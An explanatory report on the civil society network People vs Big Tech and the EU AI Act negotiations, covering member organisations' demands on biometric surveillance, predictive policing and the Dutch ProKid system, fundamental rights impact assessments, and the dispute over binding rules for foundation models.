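# People vs Big Tech and the negotiation of the EU AI Act

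## What is People vs Big Tech, and what was the EU negotiating?

People vs Big Tech is a network of civil society organisations, mostly European, that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. It began in the summer of 2021, a few months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Over the next three years, while the EU institutions negotiated the law, many of the network's members wrote letters and ran petitions about it, but the network itself appears not to have taken part. Its founding text does not mention the AI Act, and its press releases and news lists from those years include no statement on it. Statements on the Act from this circle therefore probably come from particular organisations, and it is worth checking which ones signed.

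### A network built around other laws

In 2021 the EU was also working on the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets rules for how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and risks to the public, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors and customers. The network was formed because of the DSA. According to People vs Big Tech's *2021*, a look back at the network's first six months, twelve organisations met that June because they wanted to bring citizens, and groups from outside Brussels, into the fight over the DSA.

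They kept the structure loose. Anyone could use the shared hashtag and visual identity, and members opted in to individual actions "where they saw fit". That first autumn the actions included a Twitter storm aimed at the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, a campaign against a trade secrets exemption that would have let platforms withhold data from researchers, and six joint letters. Because participation was opt-in, joining did not commit an organisation to every later position, and a letter from one member did not automatically represent the network.

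What members do sign is a short founding text, People vs Big Tech's *The People’s Declaration* (2021), of which the earliest known copy dates from 13 July 2021. The signatories address European legislators, call a strong DSA the first important step, and make three demands:

- "Turn off the manipulation machine." Platforms should redesign their recommender systems, the software that picks what each user sees next, give users real control over them, and answer for it if they fail.
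- "Stop surveillance for profit." The DSA and DMA should end advertising that depends on tracking people, and nobody should have to accept profiling in order to use a service.
- "Put people back in charge." Regulators need stronger powers, including audits that companies cannot game, so that Europe does not repeat the weak enforcement of its data protection law, the GDPR.

The text does not discuss AI. A copy that People vs Big Tech circulated in August 2021, with 34 signatories, is entirely about platforms, advertising and enforcement. By 27 June 2024, five weeks before the AI Act entered into force, the text had changed to appeal to legislators "globally" and to address those who enforce laws as well as those who pass them. The letters "AI" occur only in the names of signatories, such as AI Forensics and Women in AI. The Danish and Polish translations on the network's site in 2026 still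 have the 2021 wording.

The algorithms in the Declaration are those of social media feeds, and the laws it invokes are the DSA, the DMA and the GDPR. Modern recommender systems are AI in the ordinary sense, but the Declaration gives no basis for attributing to 120 organisations a view on police facial recognition or on how developers should test a language model.

By the end of 2021, 113 organisations from 23 of the 27 member states and the UK had signed. The network put their combined membership at 71 million people. Growth then slowed. The June 2024 list has 122 entries, including AI Forensics twice, while People vs Big Tech elsewhere gives the figure as 123. The numbers later climbed again. One copy of the Declaration from 2026 has a counter showing 155 above a list of 170 names, and a newer copy has a counter showing 170 and a list of 172. The counters lag behind the lists, so the lists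 are the better guide to when an organisation joined. Greenpeace and the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis, for instance, are on the 2026 lists but not the June 2024 one, and should not count as members for anything they signed in 2023.

People vs Big Tech credits Ekō, an international campaign group formerly called SumOfUs, and Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, with supporting its website. The cosmetics company Lush also raised money for the network's campaigns by selling a bath bomb called The Cloud in its online shops in twelve countries and donating the whole price less VAT, according to People vs Big Tech's *ESC Big Tech this Black Friday*. CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *Bath bombs vs Big Tech* (2023) dates the sale to November 2023. Ekō's demands are easy to mistake for the network's because Ekō helps pay for the website, has been a signatory of the Declaration since 2021,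 and ran its own AI Act campaign.

### The path of the AI Act

The Act grew out of the Commission's 2018 AI strategy, which aimed to promote investment in AI and its uptake, according to the chapter *The European Union's AI Act*. The Commission proposed the law on 21 April 2021. It needed the approval of both the Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the directly elected Parliament. Each first settled its own version, the Council on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023.

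The Council, the Parliament and the Commission then negotiated a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. They reached a political deal on the night of 8 December 2023, which Fortune (2023) considered just in time to avoid disruption from the coming European elections. The Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46 (Fortune, 2024), and the Council followed on 21 May. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 (Euronews), though most of its duties were to apply later, in stages.

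Campaigners dislike trilogues because outsiders cannot see who is conceding what. Before the 2022 DSA trilogues, the network warned that member states could go back on commitments unless the public kept up the pressure. The same worry is why civil society groups wrote so many letters on the AI Act in the second half of 2023.

### Four tiers, and a technology that fitted none of them

The Commission built its proposal around uses. What counted was the purpose of an AI system, and the purpose put it in one of four tiers:

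- Some practices are illegal. In the December 2023 deal these included social scoring, emotion recognition in the workplace, systems that exploit vulnerable people, and sorting people by race or sexual orientation from their biometric data.
- High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy duties. Most of them are in fields that the Act lists in an annex, such as hiring, education, policing, migration and access to public benefits; others are safety components of products like medical devices. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, has to manage its risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible and show that it conforms to the rules before selling it. The deployer, meaning the company or public body that uses it, has duties too.
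- A third group only has to be open about what it is. A chatbot's users must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine, for example.
- Everything else, from spam filters to most video games, carries no new duties specific to its risk.

The same technique can fall into different tiers depending on its use. Software that ranks texts by relevance does not concern regulators when it sorts a mailbox, but it is a high-risk system when an employer uses it to sort job applicants.

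A model like the one behind ChatGPT fits badly into this scheme because it has no single purpose. One customer may use it to write advertising copy and another to screen applicants for social housing. If duties depend on the use alone, the developer can say that it never intended any risky use. The housing office must then meet those duties, although it did not train the model, cannot inspect the training data and has little means of testing it. Tying duties to the model instead would require its developer to meet them before knowing how the model will be used. Companies argued that this would regulate the technology itself, when the law was meant to regulate its applications.

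More people cared about the regulation of general-purpose AI after ChatGPT came out, but the EU was already working on it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council settled its position, and the Council's text already had provisions on general-purpose AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected sharply to one of them, Article 4c. Its *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) called the clause a loophole through which developers could shed responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. By April 2023, the *GPAI Policy Brief* (2023) could name Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard alongside ChatGPT. In June the Parliament added duties for the developers of "foundation models", models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Davies (2023) reported in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* that these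 models had become a sticking point in the trilogues by November.

The final Act calls them "general-purpose AI models" and covers them in a chapter separate from the four tiers. Texts from 2023 often use the two terms interchangeably. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see this as a significant shift from reacting to new technology towards regulating it in advance, but they leave open whether authorities can enforce the rules and whether the rules will last.

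### Who was speaking

Civil society statements from these years come from the network itself, its member organisations, and a separate coalition led by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based association of digital rights groups. Many of the same names appear in statements from all three, which makes the sources easy to confuse.

The network does publish under its own name. In a press release of 7 March 2024, *Momentum Grows to Tackle Toxic Social Media Algorithms*, it joined the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon in asking the Commission to make recommender systems "safe by default" before the European elections. More than a dozen organisations signed the accompanying letter. The Parliament was due to vote on the AI Act six days later, but the release concerns social media.

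Member organisations also speak in their own names, alone or in groups. Ekō, for example, published its AI Act campaign page, *Send your message to MEPs*, on its own. Ekō asked supporters to email members of the Parliament and press for a definition of AI broad enough to cover any system that seriously threatens fundamental rights. It named two of the network's usual targets, Facebook and TikTok, and their "toxic AI-powered algorithms".

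The closest thing one can find to a People vs Big Tech position on the AI Act is the letter in *Big Tech companies are threatening the AI Act*, which the global campaign organisation Avaaz published with eleven others about two weeks before the final talks of 2023. It is not the network's position, because neither the network nor more than a hundred of its members signed it. The signatories opposed voluntary codes for general-purpose AI and wanted compulsory studies of how high-risk systems affect people's rights. Eleven of the twelve are on the Declaration's list of June 2024. The exception is the Future of Life Institute, a US-based non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Some of the eleven could have joined in the roughly seven months between the letter and that list, but all except digiQ and AI Forensics were already on a much shorter list of 69 names that The London Story, another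 member, published.

The EDRi-led coalition, which EDRi calls "our AI civil society coalition", produced most of the large joint statements from 2021 onwards. *150 human rights organisations call on EU institutions to protect people’s rights* (2023), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), one of the groups involved, announced that 150 organisations backed a common set of demands as the trilogues began. Neither ECNL nor EDRi has signed the Declaration. Amnesty International and the European Network Against Racism (ENAR) had both signed it by August 2021, and both also supported the coalition's statement. ENAR's *The EU AI Act Must Limit Surveillance* announced that support under ENAR's own name and did not mention People vs Big Tech. The coalition and People vs Big Tech therefore overlap, but neither is a branch of the other.

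### Did the network ever take a position on the Act?

No statement on the AI Act in People vs Big Tech's own name was found for 2021 to 2024, though the evidence is fairly good for some periods and thin for others. The posts the network listed for late 2021 and 2022 include a briefing for the DSA trilogues, reactions to votes in the Parliament and a poll of small businesses on tracking-based advertising, but nothing on AI legislation. Its archive of eighteen articles on the DSA and DMA, compiled between 2021 and 2023, extends to the risk assessments that large platforms had to submit to the Commission in August 2023. That month the network published *Safeguarding Europe's 2024 Elections*, in which 56 organisations asked for firm enforcement of the DSA.

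The AI Act went from its hardest negotiations to becoming law between autumn 2023 and autumn 2024. People vs Big Tech's news list for roughly that year includes items on recommender systems, protecting children, a media exemption that the network feared would shelter disinformation, the Lush bath bomb and a manifesto for a new digital economy, but none on the AI Act. The Act is also missing from the achievements the network claims on its site, which concern advertising, disinformation, Meta and discriminatory job ads. AI gets one passing mention there, as a technology whose direction the big companies are dictating "in ways that harm us".

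These lists have gaps in 2022 and 2023 and do not include social media posts, so a brief comment remains possible, but a sustained campaign is much less likely. The probable reason is that the organisers had founded the network for the DSA and, once that law had passed, turned to getting it enforced. The AI Act was still relevant to their subject. In its June 2023 position, the Parliament wanted to classify the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms as high-risk, but this proposal was dropped during the trilogues.

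The network has since taken up AI. *AI, Big Tech’s valentine*, an issue of its newsletter about the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, covers the energy that data centres consume and the governments' enthusiasm for deregulation. In 2026 People vs Big Tech backed calls for a moratorium on new large-scale data centres and campaigned against weakening the EU's digital rules.

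## What did member organisations demand on biometric surveillance and the rights of affected people?

Members of People vs Big Tech made most of their demands on surveillance and redress by signing joint texts from the EDRi-led coalition. The three main texts are a statement of November 2021, when the Parliament and the Council were starting to amend the Commission's proposal; a statement of July 2023, as the trilogues began; and a letter of 8 December 2023, the last day of the talks. The network itself did not sign any of them. The signatories wanted outright bans on predictive policing and on facial recognition in public, and rights for people affected by any AI that remained legal.

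### Who wrote and signed the three texts

| Text | Drafters | Signatories | Members among the signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 statement | Ten organisations, including one member (Panoptykon) | 115 organisations at launch | 13, perhaps 15 |
| July 2023 statement | Thirteen organisations, including three members (Amnesty International, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Panoptykon) | 150 organisations | 20, perhaps 21 |
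| 8 December 2023 letter | Not named | 70 organisations and 34 experts | 4, perhaps 5 |

AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists the signatories for 2021, Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* lists those for July 2023, and EDRi's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023) lists those for December 2023. The member counts come from comparing these names with lists of organisations that signed the People's Declaration, and are slightly uncertain. The closest list for 2021 is from The London Story, though it is incomplete. The closest for both 2023 texts is the June 2024 list from People vs Big Tech, which also includes two more signatories of the 2021 statement, the Portuguese group Defesa dos Direitos Digitais and the union federation UNI Europa.

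The doubtful cases in 2023 are Transparency International, whose EU office and several national branches are members, and The Good Lobby Italia, which may or may not belong to the member called The Good Lobby. The July total of 150 counts ECNL and the German group D64 twice, so it is a little high.

Members made up at most about one in seven signatories of any of the three texts. Amnesty International, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Panoptykon were the only members to sign all three.

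### A ban without exceptions

The 2021 signatories already wanted to prohibit remote biometric identification in public, emotion recognition, discriminatory biometric categorisation, the prediction of crime, and the profiling of migrants. They also listed social scoring and "AI physiognomy", the attempt to read a person's character from their face or body. By July 2023 the demands had become more exact:

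- A full ban on remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, both live and from recordings, "by all actors, without exception".
- A ban on all predictive and profiling systems in policing and criminal justice, whether they target individuals, groups or places.
- A ban on using AI to infer people's emotions and mental states.
- A ban on sorting people by sensitive or protected characteristics from their biometric data. In public spaces the ban would cover all biometric categorisation and all automated detection of behaviour.
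- In migration, a ban on individual risk assessments and profiles based on personal and sensitive data, and on predictive systems used to stop, curtail or prevent migration.
- No blanket exemption for AI that governments develop or use for national security, and no special exceptions for police and migration authorities.

The Commission's proposal was much narrower on the first point, banning only live identification by law enforcement, with exceptions. The police could still have filmed a demonstration and identified the participants the next day, as long as they met the duties for high-risk systems.

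Most of the coalition's reasons concerned discrimination. According to EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights*, AI directs police and immigration officers towards areas they already watch too closely. Fair Trials' *Automating Injustice* (2021) explains how this happens. Police records show whom the police have stopped and arrested, not who has committed crimes. If officers stop Roma or Black people more often, a system built on those records will rate those groups as riskier, giving officers another reason to stop them. (Fair Trials, a criminal justice organisation, helped draft the first two statements but is not on the Declaration lists.)

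The same problem affects Amsterdam's Top600, a list of young people whom the city and police consider likely to commit serious crimes. A defence lawyer said the police arrested one client, "Jesse", whenever they were looking for a street robber, although no judge had convicted him of street robbery. Arrests counted towards staying on the list, so he could not get off it. Avaaz, a member of the network, used Jesse's case in its own AI Act campaign.

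Fair Trials also objects that these systems single people out for something they have not done, which conflicts with the presumption of innocence. This objection would stand even if the data were perfect, which is probably why the coalition asked for a ban on predictive policing when it was willing to accept safeguards for other high-risk AI.

### The case for police exceptions

Governments' strongest case was for live facial recognition in a few urgent situations. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have allowed police to use it to search for particular victims of crime, including missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of serious crimes. Police would normally have needed permission from a judge or an independent authority first. If someone has just abducted a child and the cameras at a railway station could pick out her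 face, a ban without exceptions would stop police from using them to search for her. Governments could also point out that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

Computer Weekly's *Civil society groups call on EU to put human rights at centre* (2023) reported that the Council was trying to widen the exemptions for police and migration authorities and keep more of their AI use secret, while the Parliament wanted to ban predictive policing completely and have public bodies register their high-risk systems.

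The organisations made their most forceful reply on 8 December, in a letter published by EDRi. They accused governments of wanting to let police discriminate by race, gender, sexuality, religion and political views through predictive policing and biometric categorisation. They called these tools "ineffective at keeping us safe" and said that academics had widely discredited AI "lie detectors", which governments wanted to keep for policing and migration. They pointed out that the UN human rights chief and the EU's data protection authorities supported the Parliament's bans.

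This is a good reply to much of what the Council wanted, but it does not deal with the abducted child. The signatories' letter neither discussed such cases nor gave evidence that live facial recognition fails to find missing people. Their objection to mass surveillance was a better argument. A camera system can only find one face by scanning every face that passes, so even a narrow exception for the police affects everyone who walks by. A city also has to install the equipment before the emergency happens. Someone could accept all that and still think the search worthwhile.

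The governments' strongest cases do not support the rest of their position, though. Finding a missing child requires recognising a known face, not forecasting who will commit a crime, inferring an asylum seeker's emotions or sorting a crowd by ethnicity.

### Rights against the systems that stayed legal

The coalition's other demands concerned AI that would remain legal, such as software that helps decide who gets welfare. Under the Commission's proposal, most duties fell on the provider. AlgorithmWatch and the other signatories of 2021 objected that risk also depends on where and how someone uses a system, and that nobody can fully determine that risk in advance. They therefore wanted duties for deployers and rights that affected people could use themselves.

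The main duty the signatories wanted for deployers was a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). By July 2023 they wanted every deployer, public or private, to carry out and publish one before each deployment of a high-risk system, and to involve civil society and the people affected. Applying this duty to private companies was contested. Avaaz and its co-signatories told negotiators that 89% of the Spanish small and medium-sized businesses it had polled supported FRIAs. Those businesses all developed or used AI, but the poll was the campaign's own, so it is weak evidence of business opinion in general.

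Deployers of high-risk systems and anyone using AI of any kind in the public sphere would also have to register that use in a public EU database beforehand. Police and migration authorities would not be exempt.

The July statement also calls for several rights for individuals. People would receive notice when an AI-assisted decision affected them and could ask for information about it. They could complain to a national authority, have someone represent them, and obtain an effective remedy if a system infringed their rights. Public interest organisations could bring complaints without waiting for a victim to come forward. The 2021 signatories had asked for some of these rights in different words, including a right to an explanation and a right to go to court.

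Nearly all of this depended on a system counting as high-risk, so the coalition also fought over Article 6, which governs classification. Both the Council and the Parliament had added a test that would let providers argue that a product was not high-risk, even if its use was on the Act's list. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group that helped draft both statements, told Computer Weekly that providers would be "hugely incentivised" to opt out in this way. The July signatories wanted to restore the Commission's original classification and set clear duties for providers of general-purpose AI.

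The December letter has none of these detailed rights demands. Its signatories mentioned transparency and accountability only to oppose exempting police and migration authorities from them. By the last day, they seem to have been focusing on the bans they were about to lose.

### What the rights would have meant for a child flagged by ProKid

Avaaz illustrated the need for such rights with ProKid 12-SI, a Dutch police system that looked for children under 12 at risk of a criminal career. According to Avaaz, ProKid assigned the wrong risk level to a third of the children it evaluated, and as a result "over 800" children were wrongly registered with the police, referred to child protection services and removed from their families. The "third" is roughly right, but the rest of the claim does not match the primary source.

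Abraham, Buysse and colleagues (2011) evaluated the system for the Dutch justice ministry in *Pilots ProKid Signaleringsinstrument 12- geëvalueerd*. Between 1 September and 1 December 2010, ProKid flagged 2,444 children in four police regions as yellow, orange or red, the three levels of concern. About a third of these flags resulted from system or registration errors or were based on irrelevant incidents. The figure "over 800" probably comes from this evaluation, since a third of 2,444 is about 815 and the regional charts add up to 850 old, irrelevant or erroneous flags.

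But those charts show why police staff did not pass a flag on. Quality controllers checked the flags by hand and rejected these ones. They referred 681 other children to the youth care agency. They may have missed some errors, but the evaluation does not support the claim that 800 wrongly flagged children were referred. Nor does it show that children were removed from their families. For the referred children who needed help, the evaluators' summary mentions local services, specialised youth care and further investigation. Fair Trials, which Avaaz appears to have relied on, wrote only that families could "potentially" lose their children.

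ProKid's ordinary scoring rules are troubling even without the exaggeration. According to Abraham and colleagues, the system rated a child yellow after three police records as a victim or witness within a year, and orange after ten, even if nobody had ever suspected the child of anything. It also counted the previous twelve years of incidents at the child's address and of police records on the people living there.

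ProKid uses fixed rules, not machine learning, so whether the law covers it also depends on how the law defines AI. The Commission's proposal covered logic-based and statistical methods, which would probably have included ProKid. Access Now warned in *The EU Needs An Artificial Intelligence Act That Protects Fundamental Rights* of a leaked Council plan to narrow the definition drastically. Under a narrow enough definition, a family would have had none of the rights below.

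Suppose the police database gives the wrong address for a nine-year-old girl. Her only record is as the victim of a bicycle theft, which leaves her white, the level for no apparent risk. The wrong address has more than thirty records, so ProKid raises her to orange. The coalition's demands would have helped her to different degrees:

- With a ban on police profiling, there would have been no flag.
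- An FRIA would have required the police to consider, before using ProKid, what happens to children who are victims or whose data is wrong. It would not have corrected her address.
- Public registration would have let her parents, or a journalist, find out that the police used such a system, but not that it had flagged her.
- Notice would have mattered more. In the pilots, parents were due a letter only when the police passed information about their child to another agency, and the letter became compulsory only partway through. With a right to information as well, her parents could have asked where the orange came from and found the wrong address. If a controller had quietly rejected the flag, it is less clear that the July wording, which covers people "affected" by a decision, would have entitled them to hear about it.
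- An individual complaint would have given them an authority to ask for a correction. A public interest group could have gone further and challenged the rule that being a victim raises a child's score, which few parents would have the time or knowledge to do.
- An effective remedy should have meant deleting the flag and telling the youth care agency about the mistake, although the signatories did not specify what form remedies should take.

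The FRIA looks like a weaker safeguard here than the campaign suggested. Avaaz wrote that an FRIA "would have prevented" the injustice of the Top600. But when the Dutch government commissioned a study of ProKid, Abraham and colleagues found that it did not work properly in any of the four regions, and responded with conditions for a national roll-out. Five years later, according to Fair Trials, Amsterdam used ProKid assessments to put 125 people on the Top400, a companion to the Top600 for younger children. The July signatories wanted deployers to carry out and publish FRIAs but did not ask for them to require anyone's approval, so a police force could have published an unfavourable one and kept using the system.

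The ban would have protected the girl most reliably, but it had a drawback that the coalition's texts do not discuss. Abraham and colleagues estimated that in those three months ProKid led to the referral of 115 to 202 children who needed help and were not yet known to care services. They also cite a 2008 validation study from Radboud University, which found that ProKid was good at predicting which children would appear in police records again. "Ineffective" is therefore too sweeping a word for such tools, although a child can reappear in police records without committing a crime, for example by being a victim twice.

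## Why did they want binding rules on foundation models, and how did they answer France, Germany and Italy?

Members of People vs Big Tech wanted binding rules on foundation models because they did not trust developers to regulate themselves and thought a model's defects would spread to every product built on it. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. Eleven organisations on the network's membership list answered in a joint letter, and Amnesty International answered separately. The network again appears to have published nothing. The members had good reasons to distrust the codes, but some of the numbers they cited were weaker evidence than they seemed.

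### Who should answer for a model with many uses?

The negotiators had to decide how to divide legal duties between the developers of foundation models and the companies that build products on them. Suppose a small company builds a hospital chatbot on a large developer's language model, and the chatbot tells a patient to take two medicines that are dangerous together. The small company can add warnings but cannot fix the model, and the developer may never have heard of the hospital.

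The large developers wanted the duties to fall on companies like the chatbot maker. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) traces their campaign to 2022, using freedom of information requests and interviews with about a dozen insiders and experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a network member that investigates corporate lobbying, published the report. In April 2022, Google vice-president Marian Croak said that general-purpose models should not have to meet the rules for high-risk systems. Google then told the Commission that some of those rules "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". That autumn, Microsoft argued that the Act did not need a section on general-purpose AI.

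France took the opposite position in 2022, at least formally. While it held the Council's rotating presidency that year, it proposed that developers of general-purpose systems check their own products against a lighter version of the high-risk rules. Google complained that this shifted the whole burden to the developers.

### Parliament's duties and the Spanish compromise

In March 2023 the two MEPs leading the Parliament's work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems like ChatGPT as high-risk if they wrote complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a conservative MEP, objected that many harmless activities would then become high-risk. The Parliament settled on something lighter in June. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* describes the main duties in its new Article 28b:

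- Developers of foundation models would have to show the authorities what risks they could reasonably foresee to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.
- Developers of generative models would also have to make clear that AI had produced the output, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used in training.

Sarah Chander of EDRi thought this covered much less than the Parliament's earlier plans. It would still have changed what companies did, since Stanford researchers found that most developers did not yet meet the proposed requirements and were especially bad at disclosing their use of copyrighted data and energy.

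By October the negotiators were considering tiered rules for foundation models. Independent auditors would regularly check the "very capable" models in the top tier, and the companies developing them would need a strong plan for reducing risks. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that this tier would cover about ten providers, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, tried to find a compromise. Its text reserved the stricter duties for "high-impact" models. It defined these as models that were trained on large amounts of data, had capabilities "well above the average" and could spread systemic risks. Other models would have only basic transparency duties.

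Some supporters of strict rules also criticized the definition. AlgorithmWatch's *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023) objected that Spain was measuring a model's size and performance, which are poor indicators of its effect on society. Someone with bad intentions can do a lot of harm with an average model, and more training can make a model safer. AlgorithmWatch, which is not on the network's lists, also disliked a clause that let developers disclaim responsibility in their terms of use if they made reasonable efforts to detect abuse. It wanted each party to be responsible for what it controls. In the hospital example, the developer would be responsible for the training data and the chatbot maker for how the chatbot handles questions about medicines.

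### What France, Germany and Italy proposed

On 10 November the talks stalled because France, Germany and Italy rejected tighter regulation of foundation models, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). The Parliament's officials walked out. About a week later the press obtained a "non-paper", an informal document governments use to test support for a position, in which the three countries set out their alternative.

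France, Germany and Italy's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) starts from the principle that the Act regulates applications of AI, not the technology, because the risk lies in the application. The three governments accepted rules for general-purpose AI *systems*, meaning products that people can put to specific uses. They opposed "un-tested norms" for the foundation models underneath these systems and suggested "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

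Under the three governments' proposal, each developer of a foundation model would have to publish a model card, a document describing how the model works and what it can and cannot do. The card could include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A new governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the body would publicise suspected violations when that served transparency.

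Nobody would face sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and did not correct the problem, the EU could set up a system of sanctions after another impact assessment.

The paper required developers only to publish a card, so a developer could report that its model ranks women below equally qualified men and comply without changing the model. A code might include further requirements, but there would be no penalty for breaking them. If the developer left the result out of the card, a competitor could report the omission, and the authority could embarrass the developer but could not fine it.

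The three governments also rejected a "two-tier approach", but didn't explain why in their paper. According to Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023), they wanted the rules on conduct and transparency to bind everyone, and there was concern that smaller providers could otherwise lose customers. The concern seems to be that customers would trust a European model less if it had to meet lower standards than an American one.

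### The case for waiting

The best argument for the codes was that in 2023 few people knew what foundation models would be used for or how to measure their dangers. An EU law takes years to amend, so legislators could be stuck with a bad threshold. DigitalEurope's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a statement by 33 representatives of the digital industry, said that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact". AlgorithmWatch, which wanted much stricter rules, had a similar complaint about the definition.

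The other argument was that a fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden for a start-up than for Google, and that European companies might leave or never get started. DigitalEurope cited Commission data suggesting that a firm of 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put a single AI-enabled product on the market. It also said that only 8% of European companies used AI, and that barely 3% of the world's AI "unicorns" (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) came from the EU.

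That last figure does not support the case against duties for model developers. It comes from a study for the Commission's original proposal, which had no such duties, and concerns companies that sell AI products. If anything, it is a reason to give developers more of the work so that small firms downstream have less.

Business leaders had made a similar case earlier. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens, signed an open letter, *Europe's chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde*, on 30 June. They warned that the Parliament's version would regulate foundation models heavily whatever their use, drive away companies and investors, and open a "critical productivity gap" with the United States. The signatories included all three founders of the French start-up Mistral AI and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist.

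But the executives listed a duty of care in developing models, standard labels for AI-generated content and safety tests before release as "requirements that must be enforced", rather than leaving them to self-regulation. They wanted the law to state broad principles and an expert EU regulator to work out the details and keep adapting them. This answers the uncertainty argument better than the three governments' paper does, because not knowing the right tests is a much stronger reason to let a regulator change them than to go without penalties.

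### How the members answered

The letter Avaaz published is undated. Its signatories wrote that EU leaders would decide "in two weeks", and the negotiators had scheduled their last session for 6 December, so the letter dates from around 22 November, a few days after the three-country paper became public.

The signatories were Avaaz, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, Defend Democracy, digiQ, Ekō, the European Public Service Union, Fair Vote UK, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, #jesuislà, Corporate Europe Observatory, AI Forensics and the Future of Life Institute. All except the Future of Life Institute were on the network's June 2024 list.

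They demanded that the negotiators keep the Parliament's compulsory fundamental rights impact assessments for all high-risk uses, public and private, and "resist any suggestion that self-administered voluntary codes of conduct are sufficient" for general-purpose models. They did not say which binding duties they wanted instead, and endorsed neither Article 28b nor the Spanish tiers. They blamed "furious lobbying" by developers and did not name France, Germany or Italy.

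The signatories argued mainly from the EU's experience with social media, where it had tried voluntary codes against disinformation and hate speech. They called the result an "utter failure" and wrote that platforms made significant changes only once the DSA obliged them to assess and reduce the harms of their services. Many of the signatories knew the subject well, since the network had formed around the DSA.

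The comparison is sound on incentives, because a company that profits from a product has little reason to report all its faults if it faces no consequences for leaving some out. The three governments could have pointed to the sanctions in their plan, but they had said only that sanctions "could" follow, after repeated breaches of the codes and a new assessment. By then other companies would have built on the models. The signatories were a little unfair to call the codes voluntary, since the model cards would have been compulsory, but without penalties this would have made little difference at first.

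On the same page, Avaaz also compared general-purpose models to bricks and concrete. Builders need to know that their materials are safe, and thousands of AI products are built on these models. The comparison directly answers the claim that risk lies only in the application. A defective brick is harmless in a pile, but it weakens every wall built with it, and the bricklayer may have no way of detecting the defect.

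The signatories also argued that general-purpose AI made FRIAs more necessary, because a FRIA examines an actual use. That sounds close to the three governments' own view, but to carry out a FRIA, the hospital would have to ask its supplier whether anyone had tested the product for particular harms, and the supplier would have to ask the developer. If the developer has no duty to test or to answer, the hospital's assessment is incomplete.

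### What the petition and the polls can support

The signatories said that nearly 240,000 Europeans stood behind them, and Avaaz later put the number at over 250,000 on its page. It is hard to know how many of these people had a view on foundation models. *From harms to hope*, an earlier Avaaz petition from the same campaign, was mainly about fundamental rights impact assessments and had tens of thousands of names. It is unclear whether Avaaz included those names in the later total.

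The signatories' figure of 89% support for FRIAs among Spanish businesses using or developing AI is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Avaaz's *4 myths busted about Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIAs) for AI* (2023) explains that the respondents were 800 people working at small and medium-sized firms, who may have had no say in what their firms did. Only one in three was using or developing AI at work, so the 89% probably comes from about 270 people. Among all 800, 85.2% agreed that the law should require a FRIA before any company deploys high-risk AI. The reported question does not mention foundation models.

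Davies reported a poll more relevant to the dispute, in which YouGov surveyed 1,000 people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain for the campaign group Control AI. More than two-thirds supported regulating foundation models, and over 80% wanted the companies that create AI models to be legally liable for damage, so that blame would not shift to the smaller businesses using them. This poll was also done for a campaign group, but it suggests that the three governments were not following public opinion at home.

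### Amnesty names the governments

Amnesty International confronted the three countries more directly in *France, Germany and Italy risk unravelling landmark AI Act negotiations*. Its secretary general, Agnès Callamard, told them to stop delaying the talks and not to give in to industry. She called the choice between innovation and regulation "a false dichotomy" that technology companies had promoted for years to avoid accountability.

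Callamard said little about foundation models. Most of the examples in the statement concern surveillance, policing, welfare and borders, which Amnesty was campaigning on with the EDRi-led coalition. She seems to have worried that a dispute over models could stop the whole law from passing, including the bans and safeguards the coalition had spent two years demanding. This fear was realistic, because European elections were approaching and there was no agreed text.

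### Did lobbying change the governments' minds?

Corporate Europe Observatory attributed the stalled talks to lobbying by Big Tech. On the day of the final trilogue, its *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* called the turnaround "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying". The organization's best-known evidence is a count of meetings published in *Byte by byte*.

Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023. Of these, 84 (86%) were with companies and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Google alone had ten meetings with Commissioners and their staff. A collection of the Parliament's published meetings, downloaded on 12 October 2023, contains 277 whose title or subject mentioned AI. Of those, 185 (66%) were with industry and about a tenth with civil society.

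These figures are good evidence of unequal access, but they cannot explain what happened in November:

- The Parliament's data stops in mid-October, before the breakdown, and 225 of its 277 meetings took place before the June vote.
- Neither count covers meetings with national governments, and it was national governments that blocked the deal.
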